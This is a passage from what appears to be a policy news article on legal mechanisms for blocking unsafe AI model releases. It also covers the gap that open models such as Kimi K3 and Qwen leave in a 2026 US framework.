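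The remedy is less disputed than the label. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law would make the gatekeeper's duties clearer and its power harder to abuse.

It would not by itself close the gap left by open models. The August framework leaves them out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two of China's leading open models. The government can ask OpenAI to delay a launch, but people who have already downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it.
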